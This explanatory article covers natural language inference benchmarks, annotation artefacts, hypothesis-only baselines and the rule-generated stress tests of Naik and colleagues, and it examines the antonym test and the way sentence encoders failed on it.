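# Automatically constructed stress tests for natural language inference

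## Natural language inference and what its benchmark scores measure

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, is true, false or undetermined given another sentence, the premise. Older work calls it recognising textual entailment. Researchers use it to measure how well computer systems understand language, because the right answer can depend on almost anything in a sentence, such as a quantifier, a pronoun, a tense, a number or a "not". They usually report a single figure, the percentage of sentence pairs that a system labels correctly. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), Naik, Ravichander and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University generated six kinds of test by rule, each aimed at one phenomenon. They found that models with over 70% on the standard benchmark fell close to chance or below it on some of these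 tests.

### Premise, hypothesis and label

Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is labeled entailment, since dogs are animals and a field is outdoors. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is labeled contradiction, because the dogs cannot run and sit at once. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is labeled neutral, because the dogs may or may not be young, and may or may not be after a stick. The label also depends on which sentence is the premise. If "There are animals outdoors" were the premise and "Two dogs are running through a field" the hypothesis, the label would be neutral, because the animals could be cows.

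Some of these labels would be wrong under the definition used in logic, where a premise entails a hypothesis only if no possible situation makes the premise true and the hypothesis false. A field, for example, can be under a stadium roof. Textual entailment requires only that a typical person who reads the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is most likely true. This judgment relies on ordinary knowledge of the world, so people sometimes disagree about it.

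It also leaves open whether the two sentences are about the same thing. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of one sentence reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific and another reporting that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The two contradict each other if there was one boat, and are neutral if there may have been two. Both assumptions cause problems when applied to every pair. If every pair must describe a single event, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts an unrelated one about a sandwich, but without that requirement only broad general statements can contradict each other.

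### How crowdworkers wrote the benchmarks

Bowman and colleagues avoided this problem by using photo captions. To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), they showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a photo's caption but not the photo, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. Both sentences in a pair therefore describe the same scene. The example of the dogs in the field comes from the workers' instructions. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs, whereas earlier hand-labelled sets from the textual entailment challenges had fewer than a thousand each. SNLI was the first corpus large enough to train neural networks that could compete on the task.

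Photo captions are short and concrete, and they seldom involve belief, obligation or time. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) therefore repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres of American English, including telephone conversations, fiction, government reports, travel guides and the 9/11 Commission's report. The resulting corpus, MultiNLI, has about 433,000 pairs. Its training data covers only five of the genres. The matched development and test sets use those five, and the mismatched sets use the other five, so comparing a model's scores on the two shows whether it can handle unfamiliar kinds of text.

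Four more workers labeled each development and test pair, and the majority among the five labels became the official, or gold, label. All five agreed on 58% of the MultiNLI pairs. An individual worker's label matched the gold label about 89% of the time, which roughly indicates how much agreement one can expect from a machine. In one pair, the premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis is that the speaker enjoys cheese too much to give up dairy. Three of the four additional workers labeled this pair neutral, and one labeled it entailment.

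Because each worker wrote one hypothesis per label, the three labels are about equally common. Random guessing scores 33%, and always giving the most frequent label scores 35 or 36%. Both corpora remain in use, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) tests large language models on their development sets.

### The sentence encoders of 2017

*The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (Nangia, Williams and colleagues, 2017) reports the first public contest on MultiNLI, which allowed only sentence encoders. A sentence encoder turns each sentence into a fixed-length vector independently of the other, and a classifier then compares the two vectors. The organisers wanted to know how much of a sentence's meaning a model could represent in its vector, so they barred models that align the words of premise and hypothesis directly, even though such models do well at NLI.

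The best single entry shows how such a system works. Nie and Bansal (2017), in *Shortcut-Stacked Sentence Encoders for Multi-Domain Inference*, ran each sentence through three layers of a recurrent network that reads it word by word in both directions. Each layer after the first received the original words as well as the output of all the layers below it. From the last layer they kept the largest value in every dimension, which gave one vector for the premise, *v*ₚ, and one for the hypothesis, *v*ₕ. The classifier received the two vectors joined end to end with their element-wise distance and product,

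*m* = [*v*ₚ, *v*ₕ, |*v*ₚ − *v*ₕ|, *v*ₚ ⊗ *v*ₕ],

and chose one of the three labels.

On the matched development set this model scored 74.2%. Naik and colleagues list three other published encoders that scored between 70.3% and 73.7%, and a plain recurrent baseline that scored 70.2%. A model that adds up word vectors, ignoring word order, reached 63.5%. That last score should have prompted some caution, since such a model represents "the dog chased the man" and "the man chased the dog" identically.

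The organisers were more optimistic about the results. No system did much worse on the mismatched genres than on the matched ones. They had also tagged 1,000 development examples, mostly by hand, for phenomena such as negation, antonyms, quantities and long sentences, and judged the systems reasonably consistent across the tags. They based that judgement on small samples. Antonyms occurred in only 3 or 4% of the examples, at most forty pairs, and one pair could carry several tags.

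When Williams and colleagues introduced the MultiNLI corpus, they sorted its development set by linguistic phenomenon and found that 48% of the pairs containing a negation were contradictions, against roughly a third of pairs overall. Their baseline models did slightly better on pairs with a negation than on the rest, and the researchers suspected that the models were using negation to predict the label.

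### Guessing the label without the premise

If a hypothesis containing "not" is probably a contradiction, a model can label some examples correctly without reading the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier that uses only single words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of the SNLI test set and about 53% of MultiNLI correctly. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, gave a recurrent sentence encoder only the hypotheses and got 69% on SNLI and 55% on MultiNLI. Their MultiNLI score is about 20 points higher than a model would get by always choosing the most frequent label.

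The clues came from the way people write when they have to produce three sentences quickly. To contradict a caption, workers negated it, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" mark contradictions. Or they put somebody to sleep, which rules out almost any activity a photo might show. Poliak and colleagues computed, for each word *w* and label *l*, the share of the word's occurrences that carry the label:

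*p*(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*).

In SNLI, this share for contradiction was 1.00 with "Nobody", which occurred 52 times, and 0.88 with "sleeping". To write an entailed hypothesis, workers replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument", or replaced a number with "some" or "at least". To write a neutral one, they added a detail or a purpose. Gururangan and colleagues trace some of this to the instructions, where the example about the dogs has "animals" and "outdoors" in its entailed sentence and "to catch a stick" in its neutral one. Workers seem to have copied the pattern.

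The length of a hypothesis also helps predict its label. Half of the neutral hypotheses in SNLI have nine words or more, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. Many workers apparently wrote entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Length is a weaker clue in MultiNLI, perhaps because its genres differ so much. Gururangan and colleagues call all these regularities annotation artefacts.

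A label can be guessed from the hypothesis, but this does not prove that the better models guess. To test whether they do, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into Easy pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and Hard pairs, which it got wrong. They then ran three strong models that read both sentences. The table shows their results for the best of these, the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN), as percentages correct.

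| Test set | Most frequent label | Hypothesis only | DIIN, all pairs | DIIN, Easy | DIIN, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 |
| MultiNLI matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |
| MultiNLI mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 76.5 | 86.8 | 64.4 |

The gap of more than 20 points led Gururangan and colleagues to conclude that the field had overestimated its progress and that models rely heavily on artefacts. But a model that only repeated the classifier's guesses would score zero on the Hard pairs, and DIIN got nearly two thirds of them right, so it was making considerable use of the premise. Some Hard pairs may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to artefacts. The Hard pairs also contain misleading clues of their own. Once the contradictions that contain "no" are removed, the word occurs mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses and becomes a clue to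 those labels instead. This is one reason Gururangan and colleagues doubted that removing the Easy pairs could clean the data.

Poliak and colleagues tested a model that saw only the hypothesis on ten datasets. It did better than always guessing the most frequent label on six of them, and on one, which asks about the roles that people and things play in an event, it beat the best published result. But some of that success seems to reflect knowledge about the world, since a model, like a person, can reject "The campaign was sentient" without a premise. The gains relative to guessing the most frequent label were by far the largest on the two datasets for which workers wrote the hypotheses.

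The hypothesis-only classifier has since become a routine check. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a benchmark whose writers tried to fool existing models, reports that the language model RoBERTa did hardly better with the premise than without it on the later rounds. The paper attributes this to the test's difficulty, because the same training examples were good enough to bring RoBERTa to about 86% on MultiNLI. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) also starts with a hypothesis-only model, using it to measure the artefacts that its training method is meant to counter.

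### Earlier tests of single phenomena

Hypothesis-only results show that a benchmark score is partly guesswork, but not which kinds of inference a model can make. Testing that requires examples sorted by phenomenon. Linguists had written such a collection two decades earlier, the FraCaS problems in *Using the Framework* (Cooper, Crouch and colleagues, 1996), which cover nine topics in formal semantics. In one problem, "Some delegates finished the survey on time" implies "Some delegates finished the survey", so the answer is "yes". In another, "No delegate finished the report on time" does not imply "No delegate finished the report", since somebody may have finished late, so the answer is "don't know". The pairs differ in very little except the quantifier, so a wrong answer is evidence of a specific weakness in the system.

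The weakness of FraCaS is its small size. MacCartney's *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set* counts 346 problems in the machine-readable version, including 80 on quantifiers and only 8 on verbs, so a single answer moves the verb score by 12.5 points. Only 31 of the 346 have a plain "no" for an answer, and nearly half have more than one premise, whereas the pairs in SNLI and MultiNLI have one premise each.

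Rules can produce more sentence pairs than people can write by hand. *SemEval-2014 Task 1* (Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues, 2014) describes SICK, a set of about 10,000 pairs built from 1,500 pairs of image and video descriptions. Its makers first simplified each sentence, then rewrote it in up to three ways with predictable effects on its meaning. They rewrote "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" as a sentence with a similar meaning (the turtle is hunting for food), one with an opposite meaning (the turtle is not hunting for fish) and one with nearly the same words but a different meaning (a fish is hunting for a turtle). They then paired the variants, and ten crowdworkers judged each pair.

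The rules usually produced contradictions by inserting "not", and one team in the contest reported that the presence of a negative word was enough to detect 86.4% of them. The organisers called such methods brittle and said that later versions of the data should control for them. Naik and colleagues object instead that a SICK pair may involve several phenomena at once, so that an error on it has no single explanation. FraCaS separates its phenomena but has too few examples of each.

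### Distracting sentences

A more recent model for testing came from reading comprehension, where a system answers a question by picking out a stretch of a paragraph. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added one sentence to the end of the paragraph. They made it by swapping some of the question's words for antonyms or for similar names and numbers, then turning the result into a statement with a false answer of the right type. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar. One question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gave the answer, John Elway. After the addition of a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a leading system changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

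The average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the given and the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36% across sixteen published systems. The procedure behind these figures tries several sentences on a system and keeps the most damaging one. When Jia and Liang added a random one instead, human readers lost only 3.4 points, from 92.6 to 89.2, while four systems that they studied closely still lost about 30. The systems could not distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares its words.

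Naik and colleagues took inspiration from this work but could not copy its method directly. An extra sentence about Jeff Dean doesn't change the answer to the question, but in NLI the label belongs to the premise and hypothesis together, and an added statement can change it. If "There are plants indoors" is added to the hypothesis about animals outdoors, the premise about the dogs no longer entails it. If the premise also says that the dogs are chasing a ball, the neutral hypothesis about the stick begins to look false. The method also adds a second sentence to a premise or hypothesis, each of which is normally one sentence long. A lower score means that a distractor worked, but it doesn't identify which phenomenon the model failed to handle. Naik and colleagues therefore needed label-preserving changes, which are edits that leave the correct label as it was, and they needed to know which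 phenomena to target.

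## How one model's errors became six test sets

Naik and colleagues chose which phenomena to test by studying the mistakes of a single model, Nie and Bansal's encoder, which was the best sentence encoder on MultiNLI at the time. They drew 100 pairs that it had misclassified from each of the two development sets and sorted the errors by probable cause.

### What went wrong

The most common cause of error on the matched set was word overlap, the share of words common to the premise and hypothesis. The model tended to predict entailment when the two sentences shared many words, even if one did not follow from the other, and neutral when they shared very few. Negation was the next most common cause, because words such as "no" and "not" made the model more likely to predict contradiction. The premise "Enthusiasm for Disney's Broadway production of The Lion King dwindles" entails that the show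 "was no longer enthusiastically attended", but the model predicted contradiction.

Antonyms led to the opposite mistake. Given the premise "'Have her show it,' said Thorn", the model labeled "Thorn told her to hide it" as entailment. The two sentences contradict each other, but neither contains a negative word.

The right category for an error is not always obvious. In a pair that Naik and colleagues filed under numbers, the premise reports a federal grant of 200,000 dollars to Ohio Legal Services, and the hypothesis reports a grant of 900,000 dollars to Missouri Legal Services. The model answered entailment, so it missed the difference in recipient as well as the difference in amount. In another pair, filed under real-world knowledge, the premise is "It was still night", and the hypothesis adds that the moon was shining. The official label is entailment and the model answered neutral, but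 a careful reader might agree with the model because some nights have no moon.

The table lists the published shares for the matched set, which add up to 101%. The third column gives each share in percentage points of accuracy on the whole set.

| Probable cause | Share of errors (%) | Accuracy lost (points) | Kind of stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 29 | 7.5 | distraction |
| Negation | 13 | 3.4 | distraction |
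| Real-world knowledge | 12 | 3.1 | none |
| Ambiguity | 6 | 1.5 | none |
| Antonyms | 5 | 1.3 | competence |
| Numbers | 4 | 1.0 | competence |
| Length | 3 | 0.8 | distraction |
| Grammar | 3 | 0.8 | noise |
| Unknown | 26 | 6.7 | none |

### Why rare failures barely change the score

The model labeled 74.2% of the matched pairs correctly and 25.8% incorrectly. Antonym errors were 5% of its mistakes, so fixing them all would add about 1.3 points (0.05 × 25.8). Fixing every number error would add about 1.0. Nie and Bansal had gained 1.6 points just by feeding the original words into every layer of their network. A researcher who looks only at the overall score therefore has little reason to work on antonyms.

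If each pair belongs to one group, overall accuracy is a weighted average,

*A* = Σₖ *w*ₖ*a*ₖ,

where *w*ₖ is the share of pairs that involve phenomenon *k* and *a*ₖ is the model's accuracy on them. In the sample that Nangia and colleagues tagged by hand, 3% of the matched pairs contained antonyms. At that frequency, a model could get every antonym pair wrong and still score 97%. Nangia and colleagues did notice that the encoders were weak on quantities and times, where they got between 33 and 54% right. But these pairs were also rare.

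The error analysis alone does not give *a*ₖ either, because it counts only the antonym pairs that the model got wrong. The counts are also small. Five antonym errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true share of 2 to 11%, so the possible gain is between half a point and three points.

Small samples are normal in this kind of work. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) surveyed ten papers that sorted errors by hand and found samples of 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total. The categories were also vague. When Wu and colleagues asked several experts in reading comprehension to find the errors that fit the same published description of an error type, the share they selected ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors.

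Even a well-defined category of errors may not identify their cause. Four of the ten experts in the study suspected that a question-answering model went wrong when a paragraph mentioned several people, or several numbers, that could be the answer. Wu and colleagues found 192 such errors. But the model answered 79% of the questions with several possible answers correctly, compared with 68% of all questions, so these questions were not harder than average. They then replaced the model's wrong answer in each of the 192 paragraphs with a meaningless symbol. The model switched to the correct answer in 48% of them, so distraction caused only about half of these errors.

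Naik and colleagues' categories are also guesses about causes. Stress tests provide a way to check these guesses because they include pairs whether or not the model failed on them, and some tests change one thing about a pair to see if the answer changes.

Language models can now do the sorting. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) used one to examine about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models on 35 datasets. For each answer, the model received the question, any reference solution and, where available, correct answers from other models, and it named the first major error. It then grouped these descriptions into 17 categories. The most common was faulty logical reasoning, followed by leaving out something the question required. They concentrated on tasks where the model writes out more than a label, because a label alone shows little about what went wrong. The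 encoders of 2017 produced only a label, which may be why a quarter of the errors in the table have no known cause.

### From causes to tests

A cause of error became a test if a rule could produce new pairs with a known label, regardless of how common the cause was. Length accounts for 3% of the errors and has a test, while real-world knowledge accounts for 12% and has none. People don't agree on the label of an ambiguous pair, and an error of unknown cause has no known pattern for a rule to reproduce. Real-world knowledge is a less clear-cut case. A program could draw on a database of facts, but each pair would test a different fact, and a wrong answer would show only that the model lacked that one. These three categories make up 44% of the errors, so the stress tests leave a large part of the model's failures unexamined.

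Some tests also differ from the error categories they were based on. The grammar category covered badly formed sentences, including those with agreement errors, but its test only introduces misspellings. The negation test adds a "not" that doesn't affect the label, so it measures whether a model ignores irrelevant negation but can't show whether the model handles relevant negation correctly.

Naik and colleagues divided the six tests into three classes, each with its own method of generation.

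Competence tests measure whether a model can reason about antonyms and numbers. Hand-written rules combine sentences with outside knowledge, such as a dictionary that lists antonyms, and determine the label. For instance, if a program replaces a word in a sentence with its antonym, the new sentence should contradict the old one.

The distraction tests cover word overlap, negation and length. They take existing benchmark pairs and add words that should not change the label. To keep the labels correct, Naik and colleagues added clauses that are always true, because in propositional logic joining such a clause to a statement does not change the statement's truth value. If *T* is always true, then *P* entails *H* exactly when *P* ∧ *T* entails *H*, and exactly when *P* entails *H* ∧ *T*. The same holds for contradiction. Always-true clauses therefore avoid the problem that Jia and Liang's added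 sentences would have caused in NLI.

The noise test also starts from existing pairs, but misspells a word in each at random. People can usually still read the sentence, so the label should stay the same.

The difference in starting material affects how to read the scores. A distraction or noise test has an unaltered original for every pair, so any fall from the benchmark score is due to the alteration. The pairs in a competence test are new, so a low score may mean that the model lacks the skill or that the sentences are unlike anything in its training data.

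The matched version of each distraction test has about 9,800 pairs, nearly the whole development set. The development set would have 10,000 pairs, but Williams and colleagues exclude from evaluation those on which no three of the five workers agreed. The number test has 7,596 pairs. The matched antonym test has 1,561, because it can only use sentences that contain a word with a known antonym. The user pietrolesci hosts a copy of the six tests, *stress_tests_nli*, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. The copy has about 47,800 pairs, including 9,140 with misspellings.

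### What generation by rule gains and risks

Size is the most obvious gain. For a model that gets half the pairs right, the 95% margin of error is about 0.98/√*n*, where *n* is the number of pairs. The hand-tagged sample could have contained at most forty antonym pairs, which would give a margin of over 15 points. The margin falls to 2.5 points with 1,561 pairs and about 1 point with 9,800. These figures assume that the pairs are independent, which is optimistic for pairs generated by one rule.

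Because most of the sentences come from MultiNLI, they also have the vocabulary of real speeches, novels and telephone calls, which a linguist's templates would lack. The program changes one thing at a time, so the two sentences in an antonym pair differ in a single word, whereas the pair about the grants differs in both the sum and the state. Once the rule exists, running it on new data takes almost no work.

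In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) survey 69 papers on the weaknesses of NLI data and models. They credit Naik and colleagues with the term "stress-testing" and define it as controlled evaluation of one type of reasoning or linguistic ability. They also point out that a test without its own training examples shows what a model learned from its original training data, but not what the same architecture could learn from better data.

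The main risk is wrong labels. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran a range of automatic attacks on language models, most of which swap words or rephrase sentences until the model changes its answer. They then asked people to label the results. They report that around 90% of the generated examples were invalid or ambiguous, but this figure overstates the labelling problem because it includes the 60 to 80% that automatic filters had already removed for failing to fool other models or altering too many words. Of the remaining examples, 30 to 40% were discarded because the annotators disagreed, and another 20 to 30% because the correct label had changed. Even so, roughly half of the examples that people checked had no reliable label.

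An attack that searches for any edit that changes a model's answer will often find one that changes the meaning of the sentence, and then the model's new answer may be correct. Stress tests are less exposed to this problem because the rules of Naik and colleagues make the same kind of edit whatever the model answers. Wang and colleagues included the always-true clauses in their own benchmark without having annotators check them, because they considered them valid by definition. That argument does not extend to antonyms, because a sentence and its antonym version can both be true, as with "Some doors were open" and "Some doors were closed".

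A test example can have the correct label and still contain an unnatural sentence. Few people would end a sentence with "and true is true", and an antonym chosen by a program may not suit its context. A model may then fail because the sentence is strange, but the score will look like evidence of weak reasoning.

Rules can also introduce regularities, much as crowdworkers introduced annotation artefacts into the benchmarks. The antonym rule produces only contradictions, so a model that always answers "contradiction" gets every pair right. Conversely, a model can do badly because a rule happens to trigger one of its biases.

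Naik and colleagues had three annotators check samples of the generated pairs. This gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong, and so of how much wrong labels could lower a model's score. If a tenth of the labels were wrong, a perfect model would still score about 90%, so wrong labels could not account for a score near chance. But checking pairs one at a time is a poor way to find patterns across the set, since each pair may look fine by itself.

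### The six models

Naik and colleagues tested six sentence encoders, which differ in how they produce a sentence's vector.

Two of the models are the baselines from Williams and colleagues. One adds up word vectors, and the other has a single recurrent layer and averages its outputs. InferSent, from *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (Conneau, Kiela and colleagues, 2017), has the same single recurrent layer but keeps the largest value in each dimension instead of the average. In their experiments on SNLI, this one change raised accuracy from 78.2 to 84.5%. Conneau and colleagues designed the encoder for reuse on other tasks, such as judging whether a film review is favourable.

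The fourth encoder, Nie and Bansal's, stacks three recurrent layers and keeps the largest values. *Recurrent Neural Network-Based Sentence Encoder with Gated Attention for Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes a model that does the same but adds an ordinary average and a weighted one. The weights come from the network's gates, the internal values that control how much of each word it takes in. The model also builds part of each word's vector from its letters, which could in principle help with misspellings.

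Chen and colleagues also ran a model that aligns the words of premise and hypothesis directly. It scored 76.8% on the matched test set, compared with 73.5% for their single encoder. The six models therefore do not include the strongest type of NLI system of the time.

The sixth encoder comes from Balazs, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2017), in *Refining Raw Sentence Representations for Textual Entailment Recognition via Attention*. It averages the outputs of its single recurrent layer, then compares each word with that average to set the word's weight in the final vector. Before training, Balazs and colleagues replaced numbers in the text with a single token, so the model could not distinguish a grant of 200,000 dollars from one of 900,000. They report that this replacement improved performance. The model scored 72.1% on the matched test set.

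## Replacing a word with its antonym

Naik and colleagues built the antonym test from individual premises and hypotheses in the MultiNLI development sets. Their program replaces one word in a sentence with its antonym, pairs the new sentence with the original, and labels the pair "contradiction". For example, "I love the Cinderella story" becomes "I hate the Cinderella story". The published rule covers nouns and adjectives, although "love" is a verb in this example.

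### How the program finds an antonym

A word with several meanings may have several antonyms. The opposite of "light" is "heavy" if the word describes weight, and "dark" if it describes colour. The program therefore has to choose a sense for each noun and adjective before it looks for an antonym.

It does this with the Lesk algorithm, which Michael Lesk introduced in 1986. The algorithm assumes that words close together in a text usually concern the same topic, so it looks for dictionary definitions that share words. "Pine" can mean an evergreen tree or wasting away, and "cone" can mean a solid shape or the fruit of certain evergreen trees. For "pine cone", the algorithm chooses the two definitions that mention evergreen trees.

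A simplified version compares each definition with the sentence itself. If *C* is the set of words around the ambiguous word and *D*(*s*) is the set of words in the definition of sense *s*, the algorithm chooses the sense with the largest overlap,

*s*\* = argmaxₛ |*D*(*s*) ∩ *C*|,

usually ignoring common words such as "the". Take the sentence "The airline checked the weight of the bag, which was light." A definition of "light" that mentions weight shares a word with the sentence, and one that mentions colour does not. The algorithm picks the first, the program replaces "light" with "heavy", and the two sentences contradict each other. If it had picked the colour sense, the new sentence would have described a dark bag. A bag can be both light and dark, so the label would have been wrong.

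Definitions are short, so the overlap is often zero or a coincidence. On Senseval-2, a standard test of choosing word senses, the original algorithm reached a precision of only 42% and the simplified one 58%. Part of the simplified version's precision came from using the first sense in the dictionary whenever it found no overlap.

The antonyms come from WordNet, a database of English words from Princeton University. WordNet groups words with the same meaning into sets and links related sets, such as those for "dog" and "canine". Its antonym links are sparser because they connect individual words, not whole sets. "Hot" is linked to "cold", but "steaming" is linked only to "hot", as a similar word, so a program that looks only for direct antonyms of "steaming" finds none. This helps explain why the antonym test has so few pairs.

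### When the new sentence is not a contradiction

Annotators checked a sample of the pairs, upholding 86% of the contradiction labels and judging 87% of the sentences grammatical. One of the weaker pairs contrasts "voice yes" with "voice no". WordNet lists "yes" and "no" as opposites, but the two phrases conflict only if they answer the same question.

Some kinds of antonym produce contradictions more reliably than others. Linguists call "alive" and "dead" complementary, because exactly one of them applies to any animal. "Hot" and "cold" are gradable, which means they are opposite ends of a scale. Lukewarm water is neither, but no water is both, so the two words still contradict each other. Relational antonyms, such as "teacher" and "pupil", describe the two sides of one relationship. They may not produce a contradiction, since "She is a teacher" and "She is a pupil" can both be true of a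 woman who teaches French and takes piano lessons.

Even a complementary pair of antonyms may not produce a contradiction if the two sentences can describe different things. "A dead tree stood by the road" and "A living tree stood by the road" can both be true if there were two trees. Bowman and colleagues avoided this problem by using photo captions.

### Why the encoders answered "entailment"

The six encoders scored between 6.3% and 36.4% on the matched set, where random guessing would score 33%. The model that adds up word vectors did worst, and Balazs and colleagues' encoder did best. Nie and Bansal's encoder, the most accurate of the six on the benchmark, scored 15.1%. Too few examples are mislabeled to explain these scores.

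A score of 6.3% is so far below chance that the model must have been making the same mistake repeatedly. It wrongly predicted entailment, an error that made up nearly all the mistakes of some models. The two sentences in each pair differ by only one word, and the error analysis had already shown that Nie and Bansal's encoder tended to predict entailment when the sentences shared many words.

The way these models compare sentences probably makes this worse. Words with opposite meanings appear in similar contexts ("hot" and "cold" both describe water, for example), so they tend to get similar word vectors. Two long sentences that differ only in such a word will have almost the same sentence vector. In Nie and Bansal's classifier, the difference |*v*ₚ − *v*ₕ| would be close to zero, as it is for two sentences with the same meaning.

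### A test with only one correct answer

Every gold label in this test is contradiction, so a model's score is the share of pairs it labels "contradiction". The low scores of 2018 show that the models failed to detect contradictions, but a high score could come either from recognizing antonyms or from a tendency to answer "contradiction" whenever one word has changed.

Separating these explanations requires similar pairs with a different label. Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018), in *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, made some from SNLI contradictions that contained antonyms. In one pair, the premise described an elderly woman sitting on a bench, and the hypothesis was that a young mother sits down. They replaced "young" with "aged", which made the correct label neutral. One of their models was ESIM, which aligns the words of the premise with those of the hypothesis. It had correctly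 labeled 97% of the original contradictions, but only 55% of the 294 altered pairs whose label had changed. In 100 of its 131 errors, it gave the same label as for the original pair.

The single label also limits what researchers can learn by training a model on the antonym test. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) left the test out of their experiments in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* because a model would just learn to always answer "contradiction".

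Label errors matter more when scores are high. If 14% of the labels are wrong, a model that understands every pair scores 86%, and any score above that comes partly from matching wrong labels. The best result for a fine-tuned model in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) is 89.1% on the matched set. A further gain at that level is not evidence of better understanding.

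### A checked test of single words

In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) built a similar test with more safeguards. They took premises from the SNLI training set and replaced a single word or short phrase in each to make a hypothesis. Some replacements were antonyms or mutually exclusive members of the same category, such as "saxophone" and "electric guitar". Others were synonyms or more general terms, which should produce entailment. Every new word also occurred in the SNLI training data, so failures could not be due to unseen words.

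Glockner and colleagues took most of the replacements from websites for learners of English, which avoided some of the trouble with word senses. To catch nonsense such as "Michael Syria", made from a sentence about Michael Jordan, they discarded a sentence if the new word formed a two-word sequence that occurred fewer than ten times in Wikipedia. Three crowdworkers checked each remaining pair, answering whether the two sentences described the same event, whether the second added information, and whether it was incorrect or ungrammatical. The majority answers to the first two questions determined the label, and a pair was removed if even one worker marked the second sentence as incorrect or ungrammatical. Glockner and colleagues estimate that people would score 94.1% on the finished set, compared with 87.7% on the SNLI test set.

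The labels are still very uneven. Of the 8,193 pairs, 7,164 are contradictions, 982 are entailments and 47 are neutral, so a system that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%. No system in the study scored that high. Glockner and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and advise using the set only alongside the ordinary test.

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of four neural models trained on SNLI and of a simple program that looks up the two differing words in WordNet. Decomposable Attention aligns words but ignores their order. KIM adds information from WordNet to ESIM. The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, gives equal weight to the synonym pairs, which are mostly entailments, and to all the other pairs, which are mostly contradictions.

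| System | SNLI test | New test | Antonyms | Synonyms | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7 | 51.9 | 41.6 | 97.5 | 72 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 65.6 | 70.4 | 99.7 | 81 |
| Nie and Bansal's encoder (a variant) | 86.0 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 73 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 83.5 | 86.5 | 92.1 | 87 |
| WordNet lookup | – | 85.8 | 95.5 | 70.5 | 79 |

On the raw score, the lookup program beat ESIM by 20 points. With equal weights, ESIM was slightly ahead because the lookup program missed many synonyms. ESIM's near-perfect synonym score may not reflect much knowledge of synonyms, since a model that answers "entailment" whenever two sentences look alike would also do well on them. KIM's lead is more convincing because KIM did well on both kinds of pair. On the ordinary SNLI test, however, KIM beat ESIM by less than a point.

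The variant of Nie and Bansal's encoder got 58.2% of these antonym pairs right, compared with 15.1% for the original on the test by Naik and colleagues. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the models were also trained on different data. The higher score may be partly because photo captions are short, so one changed word makes up more of the sentence, and because SNLI's crowdworkers often wrote contradictions of this kind. Label errors in the test by Naik and colleagues could account for only a small part of the gap.

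*Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders* (2018) reports that InferSent, one of the encoders Naik and colleagues tested, scored 65.6% on the same set, matching ESIM. Word alignment therefore gave no overall advantage here, though one might expect it to help when a single pair of words decides the answer.

Results by category varied far more than the totals. ESIM got 96.1% of the colour pairs right but only 3.3% of the planets, which rarely appear in photo captions. Ordinal numbers such as "fifth" and "16th" were almost as hard. ESIM got 21.0% of them right and Decomposable Attention got 2.1%. KIM scored only 5.0% on planets, although the lookup program got all of them right using the same database. The knowledge was therefore available to KIM but had little effect on its answers.

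Glockner and colleagues suspected that the hardest categories contain words with very similar vectors. Results from Decomposable Attention, which keeps its word vectors fixed during training, support this. Its accuracy on contradictions fell from 46.2% for the least similar words in their comparison to 20.2% for the most similar. But vector similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because ESIM and the encoder both adjust their word vectors during training, yet ESIM scored 25.4% on countries and the encoder 66.2%.

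### Word pairs seen in training

Glockner and colleagues counted how many contradiction examples in the SNLI training set had the original word in the premise and its replacement in the hypothesis. This count was a good predictor of ESIM's accuracy on the word pair.

| Training contradictions with the word pair | ESIM's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2 |
| 1–4 | 70.6 |
| 5–9 | 91.4 |
| 10–49 | 92.1 |
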